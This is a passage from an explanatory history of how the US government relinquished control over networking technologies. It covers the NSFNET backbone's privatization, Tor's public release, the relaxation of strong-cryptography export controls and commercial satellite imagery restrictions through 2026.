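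By March 1992 PSI served 1,500 organisations and 3,000 individuals. Smaller firms resold access to the public, and one in Boston charged $20 a month for 20 hours. Commercial organisations already made up nearly 60 percent of the internet's registered sites.

The public backbone both helped and hurt these companies. It connected the universities that their customers wanted to reach. The foundation had required TCP/IP throughout NSFNET, which created a large market for standard equipment. Before NSFNET, the most widely used packet switch cost $120,000 and ran at 56,000 bits per second. By 1992, a switch more than 25 times as fast cost under $10,000. But private providers could hardly sell long-distance service to universities that got it free, and Kahin thought this discouraged investment in rival backbones.

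Perlman argues that the acceptable use policy held back the internet's commercial growth. The argument is convincing for firms that wanted to sell information to universities, since many of these firms stayed away because they could not tell what the rules allowed. But the policy also protected PSI and AlterNet, which would have had much less to sell if the foundation had carried business traffic free of charge.

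In 1991 PSI, AlterNet and the Californian network CERFnet formed the Commercial Internet Exchange, or CIX. Each member ran a line to a shared switching point in California and paid the same fee regardless of how much traffic it sent. Members accepted one another's traffic whatever its purpose. Within a year the exchange had seven members, and a customer could reach more than 3,000 companies through them. Businesses could now deal with one another over the internet without using the government's backbone.

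### The dispute over ANS

By then Merit, IBM and MCI had found their own way to sell to companies. In September 1990 they created a nonprofit, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), in which IBM and MCI agreed to invest $10 million. ANS built the 45-million-bit-per-second network and supplied the backbone to the foundation as Merit's subcontractor. The foundation, which had previously paid for its own network, now bought space on a private one, and ANS could use the remaining capacity for other customers. In 1991 ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell that capacity.

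Wolff approved the arrangement in a letter of September 10, 1990, on two conditions. Commercial users had to pay at least the full average cost of their connections, and ANS had to spend the money on improving the network so that researchers did not get worse service. ANS proposed to put some of the revenue into a fund for the regional networks.

Only ANS could sell commercial access across the links between the new backbone and the regional networks. A regional network had to sign an agreement with ANS before it could receive commercial traffic this way, and most refused at first. Dialog, a large seller of electronic databases, bought a commercial connection from ANS, believing it would reach the whole internet. It reached only about a quarter, because ANS filtered out Dialog's traffic to regional networks that had not signed. According to Schrader, Dialog then gave up and accepted an ordinary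 connection under the research rules.

Schrader took these complaints to the House subcommittee on March 12, 1992, and accused the foundation of having "privatized the ownership of a federal resource" in secret and without competition. Schrader said the foundation had kept the terms from the public for nearly a year, given its contractor a monopoly, and paid in full for 15 months for a faster backbone when less than half of it was working. Schrader also objected that Douglas Van Houweling, who had negotiated the subcontract for Merit, was chairman of both Merit and ANS. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, was more polite about the foundation's motives but agreed that the deal had distorted competition.

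Van Houweling replied that the government had transferred no assets to ANS. ANS owned its equipment and leased its circuits, and Merit had won the original agreement in open competition. Merit and its partners had also put in more than four dollars for every federal dollar spent on the backbone.

Both men had a commercial interest in the outcome, but their claims conflict less than they seem to. Van Houweling was right about the hardware. But ANS's most valuable gain was an exclusive right to sell access to universities and regional networks, many of which public money had helped to connect. The foundation had held no competition for that right, which would have been valuable to PSI or any other provider.

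Later reviews point more to carelessness than to corruption. The foundation's inspector general concluded in 1993 that officials had acted hastily but without malice. *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) adds that the foundation had skipped several internal reviews, which made the inspector general less confident that Wolff had acted properly. Cook, a persistent critic of the deal, also filed a freedom of information request asking how the foundation had enforced the two conditions in Wolff's letter. The foundation had no documents from ANS showing that commercial users paid their full cost.

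### How the foundation closed the backbone

In June 1992 ANS and CIX agreed to connect their networks for a trial period. Later that year Congress passed an amendment by Rick Boucher, the chairman of the subcommittee that had held the hearing. It let the foundation support networks that also carried traffic unrelated to research and education, if this would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" for those uses. Since almost any paying customer helped cover a network's costs, the amendment permitted nearly all traffic. But the private providers had already been carrying unrestricted traffic for more than a year, so Congress was mostly approving an existing practice.

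The providers' lobbying probably did more to change the terms of the handover than to bring it about. Under a federal plan of May 1989, the research network was already meant to develop so that industry could "supplant the government in supplying these network services". Schrader and Kapor objected to a handover that favoured one supplier. Wolff compared the foundation's withdrawal to its earlier decision to stop paying for campus computer centres once universities could buy computing on the open market.

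The replacement for NSFNET had no single backbone that one company could control. NSF's *Network Access Point Manager Routing Arbiter Regional Network Providers* (1993) invited bids to run public exchange points, where competing networks could pass traffic to one another much as CIX members did. NSF chose four, near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. Regional networks would buy long-distance service from private companies, with a federal subsidy that would be phased out over four years. On April 30, 1995, NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone, which by then linked more than 50,000 networks in 93 countries.

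The government kept what it still needed. The armed forces continued to run their own networks, and the National Science Foundation paid MCI to operate a new, much faster one for research. The Commerce Department also supervised the internet's central directory of names and addresses until 2016.

### Tor and the need for strangers

The Navy later gave away a piece of internet technology for a different reason. The technology needed outside users to work. Packets carry the addresses of their sender and recipient, so someone watching the line can see who is contacting whom even when encryption hides the contents of the message. This is dangerous for, say, an intelligence officer abroad who needs to connect to a naval computer.

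In the mid-1990s David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson of the US Naval Research Laboratory developed onion routing, a way to hide who is communicating with whom over a network. In Tor, the best-known version, the user's software normally picks three relay computers and wraps each message in three layers of encryption. The first relay removes one layer, which reveals only the address of the second. The second removes another, which reveals the address of the third, and the third removes the last layer and passes the message to its destination. The first relay has the user's address and the third has the destination's, but no relay has both.

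Tor hides which user sent a message, but not the fact that it came through Tor. If only the Navy used the network, every website that received a Tor connection would know that its visitor worked for the Navy. If 50 of the network's 50,000 users were naval, a website that guessed "Navy" would be right about once in a thousand times. Tor therefore needs users from outside the Navy to hide the naval ones, whereas military GPS receivers became cheaper because of civilian demand but would have worked without it.

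Outsiders also had to trust the system, and few would rely on relays owned by the US military to protect their privacy. So in 2002 Syverson and two other programmers, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, launched Tor with code that anyone could inspect and reuse, and volunteers ran the relays. An independent nonprofit, the Tor Project, took over in 2006, though US government agencies continued to provide much of its funding.

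The government could not choose who used Tor. Dissidents and journalists used it, and so did the customers of Silk Road, an online drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked that year showed that the National Security Agency was trying to identify Tor users but could identify only a small fraction of them. Giving the public a degraded version, as the Pentagon did with GPS, would not have solved the problem, because government users could hide among the public only if everyone's traffic looked the same.

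## Why did the United States relax its controls on strong cryptography?

Tor relies on strong encryption, which American companies could not freely sell abroad until January 2000. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. The US government controlled exports of encryption products as if they were weapons, and in the 1990s it also tried to get access to the public's keys. It gave up both policies after software companies persuaded officials that foreign rivals would take their customers. Congress, campaigners and the courts also put pressure on the government. By then the underlying knowledge had been public for more than 20 years. British intelligence had discovered the most important idea first and kept it secret, but academics discovered it independently and published it.

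### Public-key cryptography and its short life as a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a key in secret, for example by sending a courier. This was difficult for the armed forces, which needed vast numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, at first assumed like everyone else that sharing a key was unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls changing his mind after finding a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. The report proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line to hide the speaker's voice from an eavesdropper, then subtract the noise. The callers needed no shared secret because the recipient did part of the scrambling. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work this way too, and within minutes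 he had proved that it was possible in theory.

The result is now called public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a linked private key, which lets only its holder decrypt the message. The system is secure because some calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found a suitable one in 1973. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but working out the primes from their product can take impossibly long. The product serves as the public key and the primes as the private one.

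Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of theirs, found a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. The first person secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the power of 6 to get 729, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, 15. The second secretly picks 7, does the same and announces 11. The first then raises 11 to the power of 6, and the second raises 15 to the power of 7. Both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key. The eavesdropper knows 3, 17, 15 and 11 but neither secret number. Trial and error would soon find secret numbers this small, but it is hopeless when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

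American academics with no access to the British work soon published all three results. The dates come from the papers that Ellis lists.

| Result | At GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
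| A simple way to agree on a key in the open | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Williamson's real lead was longer than three months, because he wrote the method down well after thinking of it and had described a clumsier version in January 1974.

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, immediately understood the significance of the publications. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, describes an internal memo of October 1976 which concluded that the idea was no longer secret. GCHQ still said nothing. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had invented it, and Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. GCHQ published Ellis's account in December 1997, a month after his death and 21 years after the idea became public.

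### What the government could still restrict

Nuclear secrecy law gave American officials power over private research, but Foley (2019) notes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that the NSA had no comparable law for cryptography. Its director, Bobby Inman, publicly complained that the government had too little power over outside researchers. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms-export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for asking academics to voluntarily send it their papers before publication, and by 1982 they had sent 25 without mishap.

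The government had also released a good cipher itself. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the NSA modified it, and the government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data. Officials published the method so that American companies could use it, and foreign companies then built it into their own products.

This left officials with control over exports of finished products. The State Department listed encryption as a munition and usually refused to license software with keys longer than 40 bits, although it was more lenient with products for banks. Americans could buy encryption of any strength at home, but many companies found it too expensive to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). The export controls therefore also weakened the encryption that Americans used.

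The rule was also hard to apply to information. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the programs printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk.

### How much a longer key helps

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so it has 65,536 times as many possible values.

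American officials had claimed that decrypting one DES message, which uses a 56-bit key, would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found the key to a DES message in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine combined an ordinary personal computer with a large array of custom chips and tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times:

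| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

An attacker finds the key, on average, after trying half the possible keys, which for DES would take EFF's machine nearly five days. EFF was lucky to find it after trying only about a quarter of them. Neither luck nor a machine a million times faster would help against a 128-bit key. Companies that could export only 40-bit encryption were therefore selling products whose encryption a small nonprofit could break in seconds, and raising the limit to 56 bits was a much smaller concession than it sounded.

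EFF published the machine's complete design, but only as a printed book, because putting it online might have been an illegal export.

### Clipper and the government's copy of the key

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed giving the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. The proposal relied on the Clipper chip, which NSA engineers had developed and manufacturers could put in telephones. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified, but a panel of outside experts reviewed it. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES. Assuming that computing costs would halve every 18 months, the panel estimated that breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 36 years as breaking DES did then.

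Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy. To make abuse harder, the government would split the copy in two and give one half to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. Officials called this key escrow. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many that the chip would become the standard.

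The idea had little support outside government. Only two of the 320 public comments that officials received were favourable. Cryptographers distrusted a cipher they could not inspect and warned that a central store of keys would attract thieves. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones that American agencies could listen to. In a March 1994 poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip.

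That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. This defeated the chip's purpose, since criminals could use it to encrypt calls that the police could not decrypt, though the flaw did not expose anyone's calls. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to Clipper, and by early 1995 the press was reporting that the chip was dead.

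The administration continued to seek access to encryption keys, but later versions of its plan let companies use software instead of a chip and had approved private firms hold the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. Officials would renew the licences every six months only if the companies were making progress. After two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the systems, and more than 50 eventually joined.

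The plan also needed other governments' support, because customers could otherwise buy from a country that required no access to keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the plan, and the European Commission rejected it in October. The administration gave up on key escrow at about that time, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a Royal Holloway study by Jarvis and Martin. Blaze's discovery had come three years earlier, so it is a poor explanation for the end of the wider policy.

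### PGP and free software

The programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It gave anyone with a personal computer free, strong public-key encryption for email and files. Zimmermann hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had added language to a bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain readable messages.

Giving PGP to Americans was legal, but people posted it on American internet sites, and users abroad soon had copies. In 1993 the Customs Service began to investigate Zimmermann for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 and gave no reason.

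PGP was clear evidence that export controls could not stop free software, but it worried officials less than its fame suggests. Bruce McConnell, who helped chair the White House's encryption committee from 1993 to 1997, told Jarvis and Martin that it was "background noise". Ordinary people found it too difficult to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency accepted that criminals and enthusiasts would write their own encryption, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. The agency would gladly have allowed this if guaranteed that no company earning more than $10 million a year would ever try to write its own.

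The NSA mainly feared encryption inside popular products, where people would use it without thinking about it. Only large companies could add it to these products, so export controls mostly affected firms such as Microsoft and Lotus. Those firms had overseas sales to protect and the money to lobby.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. He thought this was absurd, and to show why, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that could turn a hash function into an encryption system. In 1992 the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in February 1995.

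In April 1996 a federal judge in California, Marilyn Patel, ruled that source code, the form in which people read and write programs, is speech under the First Amendment. That December she found that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Responsibility for most encryption had just moved to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged its rules too, and Patel struck them down in August 1997. The government appealed, and the rules stayed in force.

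On May 6, 1999, an appeals court upheld Patel's ruling two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations. The law gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. They could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and no court could review the result. Fletcher called the ruling narrow and did not hold that all software is speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, argued that encryption code is mainly a tool, since most people who want it cannot read it and only want to protect their messages.

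Many accounts end with Bernstein's victory, but the timeline in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* continues for four more years. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the government had promised not to enforce some of them, and in July 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

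Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, claimed the right to publish encryption programs but lost in the trial court in 1998. As Junger recalls in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, an appeals court reversed that decision, and its opinion became the leading authority that the First Amendment protects computer programs. The reversal came in 2000, after the government had already relaxed the controls.

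### Foreign products and lost sales

Companies argued that buyers abroad could get strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, which represented more than a thousand companies, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, a cipher published by the US government. In June 1999 a study from George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. It found that these products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

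These counts show that alternatives existed, but they are weak evidence of how many customers were switching to them. The financial estimates were very rough. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. An advisory committee to the president provided better evidence the same year, when it reported that business customers would not buy software without encryption. Some American companies were getting around the controls by having foreign partners add the encryption, which helped those partners develop their skills.

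Baker still doubts that anyone examined the industry's case closely. For example, an exporter might have sold products in Turkey whose encryption keys stayed there, under the control of Turkish courts. But companies insisted that no such scheme would sell, and nobody would have relied on the NSA to judge market demand.

Microsoft and RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA method, led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. RSA Data Security's president, Jim Bidzos, spent a day with Bill Gates planning how to defeat the rules. Bidzos later recalled President Clinton telling him at a fundraiser in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

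### From munition to ordinary export

The government relaxed the controls in stages between 1996 and 2000. On November 15, 1996, Clinton moved most non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use exports. In a memorandum that day, he cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

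At first the transfer changed who regulated encryption exports more than it changed the rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group with industry funding, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the government still controlled exports and wanted access to keys. The industry's best argument against the controls was that encryption was already available from foreign sources. The Commerce Department normally exempted software on that ground, but it refused to do so for encryption.

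The administration made larger concessions in September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES. It let companies export 56-bit products without a licence, stopped asking for plans to recover keys, and allowed stronger encryption for uses such as banking and health records. But EFF had just shown that 56-bit keys were inadequate, and online commerce was already adopting 128-bit keys.

In Congress, Representative Bob Goodlatte's bill to remove most of the controls gathered 258 sponsors, well over half the House but short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In August 1999 the president's advisory committee recommended allowing 128-bit exports. On September 16 the White House announced that it would remove almost all limits on retail products, regardless of key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also let people export publicly available source code, which ended the legal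 uncertainty over programs like PGP.

### Which pressure was decisive?

Jarvis and Martin tried to settle the question by approaching 55 people who had been involved. They interviewed 11, including former officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA. Most of them thought industry had the greatest influence. McConnell said officials were more receptive to its arguments than to those about privacy. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, added a security argument, that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, the government was better off if they bought American products than Israeli or Russian ones it knew nothing about.

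Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only interviewee who dismissed industry's influence. He thought court rulings and public anger had ended the policy. Jarvis and Martin question whether George was well placed to see the lobbying. McConnell, who was well placed to see it, said he never described the court cases as important in the briefings he sent to the president.

This is good evidence about key escrow, but the study covers the court cases only until the administration abandoned that policy in 1997. The appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, after McConnell had left the encryption committee and four months before the White House's announcement. This gave the government a reason to change the controls before more judges could rule against them. The decision to exempt public source code from the controls also suggests that the litigation had some effect.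 Bernstein had been fighting for that exemption, whereas companies like Microsoft kept their source code secret and had little need for it.

Kehl and colleagues give more credit to a coalition of activists, technical experts and companies. They worked for a think tank that campaigns for strong encryption, so this account suits their cause, but it deserves to be taken seriously because many companies were willing to give the government access to keys in return for permission to export, as the alliance of 1996 showed. Privacy International's *Fighting the global crypto wars* reports that campaigners had to keep pressing companies not to accept such schemes. Without the campaigners, the industry might have accepted a compromise that opened foreign markets but left the government a way to read encrypted data. Baker thought privacy groups would probably have lost alone but were very hard to beat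 in alliance with Silicon Valley.

The spread of free software and cryptographic knowledge contributed less directly. Few officials feared PGP itself, but companies could hardly have claimed that foreigners would sell strong encryption if the methods had still been secret.

### What the government kept

The 2000 rules still restricted sales to countries under sanctions and to foreign governments and armed forces. The NSA also kept the right to see new products early. According to a Politech mailing list announcement about Bernstein's case, cryptographers had to send the agency their software before showing it to foreigners, and wait for approval if the source code was not public.

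The NSA also found other ways to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described BULLRUN, a programme in which the agency used supercomputers to break codes, influenced international standards and worked with companies to put weaknesses into their products. According to a British document from 2010, the effort had been under way for a decade, so it began at about the time the export controls ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested in covert methods because it had lost the public argument.

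One of these weaknesses was apparently in Dual_EC, a standard method for generating random numbers. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Researchers found the weakness in 2007, and *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had created it. RSA, the company that Bidzos had led against Clipper, had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products.

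The NSA often did not need to break encryption. Privacy International says companies delayed adopting it even after they were free to export it, because they thought it would slow their services and that customers did not care. Under PRISM, which began in 2007, the NSA collected emails, photos and other data from American internet companies, which could read much of what their customers stored with them.

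The old limits, which were supposed to help American intelligence, also left American users with a weakness that criminals could exploit. In 2015, 15 years after the government had lifted the limits, researchers discovered that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on the weak keys that companies had built for export in the 1990s. Engineers had never removed those keys from some products.

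As a substitute for controls on cryptography, covert access worked much better for the NSA than for the police. An intelligence agency can secretly use a weakness for years, but a detective may have to explain in court how they obtained the evidence. The FBI had been among the strongest supporters of key escrow, and it was still asking for something similar after Apple began to encrypt iPhones by default in 2014. Two years later, it went to court to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's phone, but dropped the case after reportedly paying outsiders who knew of a flaw.

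## How did governments lose their hold on satellite imagery?

American encryption companies struggled to prove that foreign rivals were taking their customers, but satellite companies had an easier case to make because France and Russia were openly selling sharper images than any US company could offer. The US government responded by licensing private satellites on the condition that it could interrupt their work in a crisis. It still has a good deal of influence over the companies that operate them. In 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld images of a war zone for months at the government's request.

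### Resolution and secrecy

The ground resolution of an image is the size of the smallest feature it can show, roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of 30 metres, a fighter jet 15 metres long is smaller than one pixel and blends into its surroundings. At 10 metres it is a smudge one or two pixels long. At 1 metre it is about 15 pixels long, and an analyst can see its wings and count the other jets on the airfield.

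For the first decades of spaceflight, only intelligence agencies had satellites that could take detailed pictures of the ground. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960 under a secret programme called CORONA, whose best images eventually showed features about 2 metres across. *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, a 1994 White House fact sheet, ranks such satellites among the country's most valuable security assets because they could monitor events around the world almost as they happened. Publishing the images would have shown opponents how much American analysts could see, and therefore what to hide.

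The public had much coarser images. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and anyone in any country could buy its images. They had a resolution of 80 metres, which was good enough to map crops and rock formations but of little use for finding weapons. Landsat was a civilian programme from the start and was never under military control, as governments restricted only sharper images.

### The attempt to sell Landsat

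The Reagan administration wanted customers rather than taxpayers to pay for Landsat. Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act in 1984, and the next year the government hired EOSAT, a joint venture of two aerospace companies, to run the satellites and sell their images. EOSAT charged up to $4,400 for an image, and many researchers stopped buying. Sales never came close to covering the cost of new satellites. By 1989 the government was so short of money for the programme that it nearly switched off the existing satellites.

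Congress took Landsat back in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, after concluding that full commercialization "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future". Budget pressure had led the government to commercialize a program that the market would not support. The White House's *Landsat Remote Sensing Strategy* (1994) lists the main users as farmers, climate researchers, state and local governments, companies and the military. Many of them had good uses for the images but little money to buy them. The government made the whole archive free in 2008, and use grew greatly.

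The idea has since returned. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the Trump administration has withdrawn funding from the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take it over.

### French and Russian competition

France launched SPOT in February 1986 and sold images with a resolution of 10 metres, three times as sharp as Landsat's best. That spring, news organisations used SPOT and Landsat images to show the damaged nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, which Soviet officials had closed to foreign reporters. The Soviet Union began selling its own 5-metre images in 1987. After the Soviet collapse, Russia needed foreign currency, and in 1992 it offered images from its military satellites with a resolution of about 2 metres.

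| On sale from | Seller | Finest resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | US government (Landsat) | 80 metres |
| 1982 | US government (Landsat 4) | 30 metres |
| 1986 | France (SPOT) | 10 metres |
| 1987 | Soviet Union | 5 metres |
| 1992 | Russia | about 2 metres |
| 2000 | Space Imaging, an American company | 1 metre |
| 2015 | DigitalGlobe, an American company | 0.3 metres |

The United States declassified its CORONA images in February 1995. For about three years before that, anyone could buy Russian images roughly as detailed as still-secret American ones from the 1960s.

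Russia's satellites used film, which they had to send back to Earth in capsules, so customers could not expect a recent picture of a particular place. Russia's image sales probably mattered less as competition than because they gave American companies that had built spy satellites an argument against secrecy. These companies were losing orders as defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, and they could now say that secrecy protected only their foreign rivals.

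### Licences for private satellites

The 1992 act also made it easier for companies to get a licence for their own satellites. In January 1993 the Commerce Department approved a satellite with a resolution of 3 metres. Lockheed, a maker of spy satellites, then asked to sell 1-metre images, which was a much harder decision for the intelligence agencies.

President Clinton settled the matter in a directive that he signed on March 9, 1994, and announced the next day. The White House fact sheet says that officials would look favourably on a satellite if comparable images were already on the world market or soon would be. In return, a company had to keep a record of what its satellites photographed and let the government see it. Under what became known as shutter control, it also had to stop collecting or distributing images when the secretary of defense or state decided that security or foreign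 policy was at risk.

Lockheed got its licence that April, and its joint venture, Space Imaging, launched the IKONOS satellite in 1999. RCFP, a press freedom group, reports that the CIA's director told the intelligence agencies in June 2002 to use commercial images "to the greatest extent possible". The following April, the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced Clinton's directive. It required federal agencies to buy from companies and reserved government satellites for work that companies could not do, so within a decade the government had gone from worrying about the industry to depending on it.

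Officials loosened the limits on resolution slowly. For years, American companies could not sell images sharper than half a metre to the public. By 2012 half-metre images from a French satellite were also on sale, and in June 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.25 metres.

Israel was a special case. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources, and officials set the limit at 2 metres. They reduced it to 0.4 metres only in 2020, a change that KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website, attributes to the sharper images that foreign companies were already selling. Those companies had been selling them for years, so officials were slow to apply the law's test.

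### The 2020 rule

The Commerce Department's current rule, issued by its agency NOAA as *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), bases the whole system on whether similar data is available from foreign sources. It sorts satellites into three tiers according to who else sells such data.

- Tier 1: buyers can already get similar data from sources that the United States does not license, such as foreign companies. The government imposes few conditions and cannot use shutter control.
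- Tier 2: only other American licensees sell similar data. An American order could therefore keep the images off the market, so operators must obey one.
- Tier 3: nobody sells similar data. The government can add further restrictions, but only temporarily.

Clinton's directive favoured satellites with foreign equivalents but let officials decide each case. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* says the government must now assess what is on the market before setting any licence conditions, and cannot add new ones after issuing the licence. The new regulations also removed most limits on resolution.

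Companies still complain about the top tier. One industry source told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that foreign firms improve their satellites faster than officials can adjust the controls, so the United States could fall behind in photographing the same spot repeatedly. Current and former officials replied that the rule had always allowed temporary limits on new capabilities. Both sides are probably right, since a company that invents something new can't cite a foreign equivalent until a foreign competitor builds one.

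### Geosat

It is hard to tell how much foreign availability contributed to these decisions, because companies were lobbying at the same time. Its influence is easier to judge in the case of the US Navy's Geosat satellite.

The Navy launched Geosat in 1985 to measure the height of the sea. The extra mass of an underwater mountain pulls water towards it, so a mountain 2,000 metres high raises the sea above it by about 2 metres. Geosat bounced radar pulses off the water and timed their return, and analysts used the heights to calculate small variations in gravity, which the Navy needed to aim missiles fired from submarines. The same measurements could reveal mountains on the seabed, so the Navy classified the data from the first 18 months, when the satellite's tracks lay closest together.

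By 1992 the Navy had released Geosat's data only for the far southern oceans. In April 1994 a European satellite, ERS-1, began a similarly dense survey of the world's seas. The survey took about a year, and scientists could use the results. The Navy declassified the rest of Geosat's data in July 1995. Two American researchers combined the two sets of measurements and in 1997 published a detailed map of the world's seabed.

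Geosat is better evidence for the effect of foreign availability than Galileo's influence on GPS policy is, because the release of its data is harder to explain by other causes. No company was lobbying to sell the data, and nobody had leaked it or sued for it. Releasing it saved no money, since Geosat had stopped working in 1990. Scientists had been asking for it, and the end of the Cold War had made officials more willing to declassify old files, including CORONA's, but those pressures had produced only a partial release before the European survey.

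### Images withheld in 2025 and 2026

The US government can still cut off access to commercial satellite images. In 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the United States had bought. It needed no power over the satellite companies to do this, because it was deciding whom to share its own purchases with.

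A wider restriction followed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Planet has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land every day, which no competitor can match. News organisations used its images to report damage to American bases and a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week, it had extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

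Planet said it wanted to stop Iran from using the images to choose targets. A spokesperson said the longer delay was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On April 4 Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery companies to withhold pictures of the conflict area indefinitely. Planet agreed and withheld everything taken since March 9, with releases only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. But Vantor, formerly DigitalGlobe, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor was already limiting who could buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating, and described this as its own longstanding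 policy.

Planet lifted its restrictions in early July, after nearly four months. It released about 250,000 images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). By November, Planet was again restricting images at the government's request. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the restrictions now covered Gaza, Lebanon and much of the Gulf, including places with no official American military presence.

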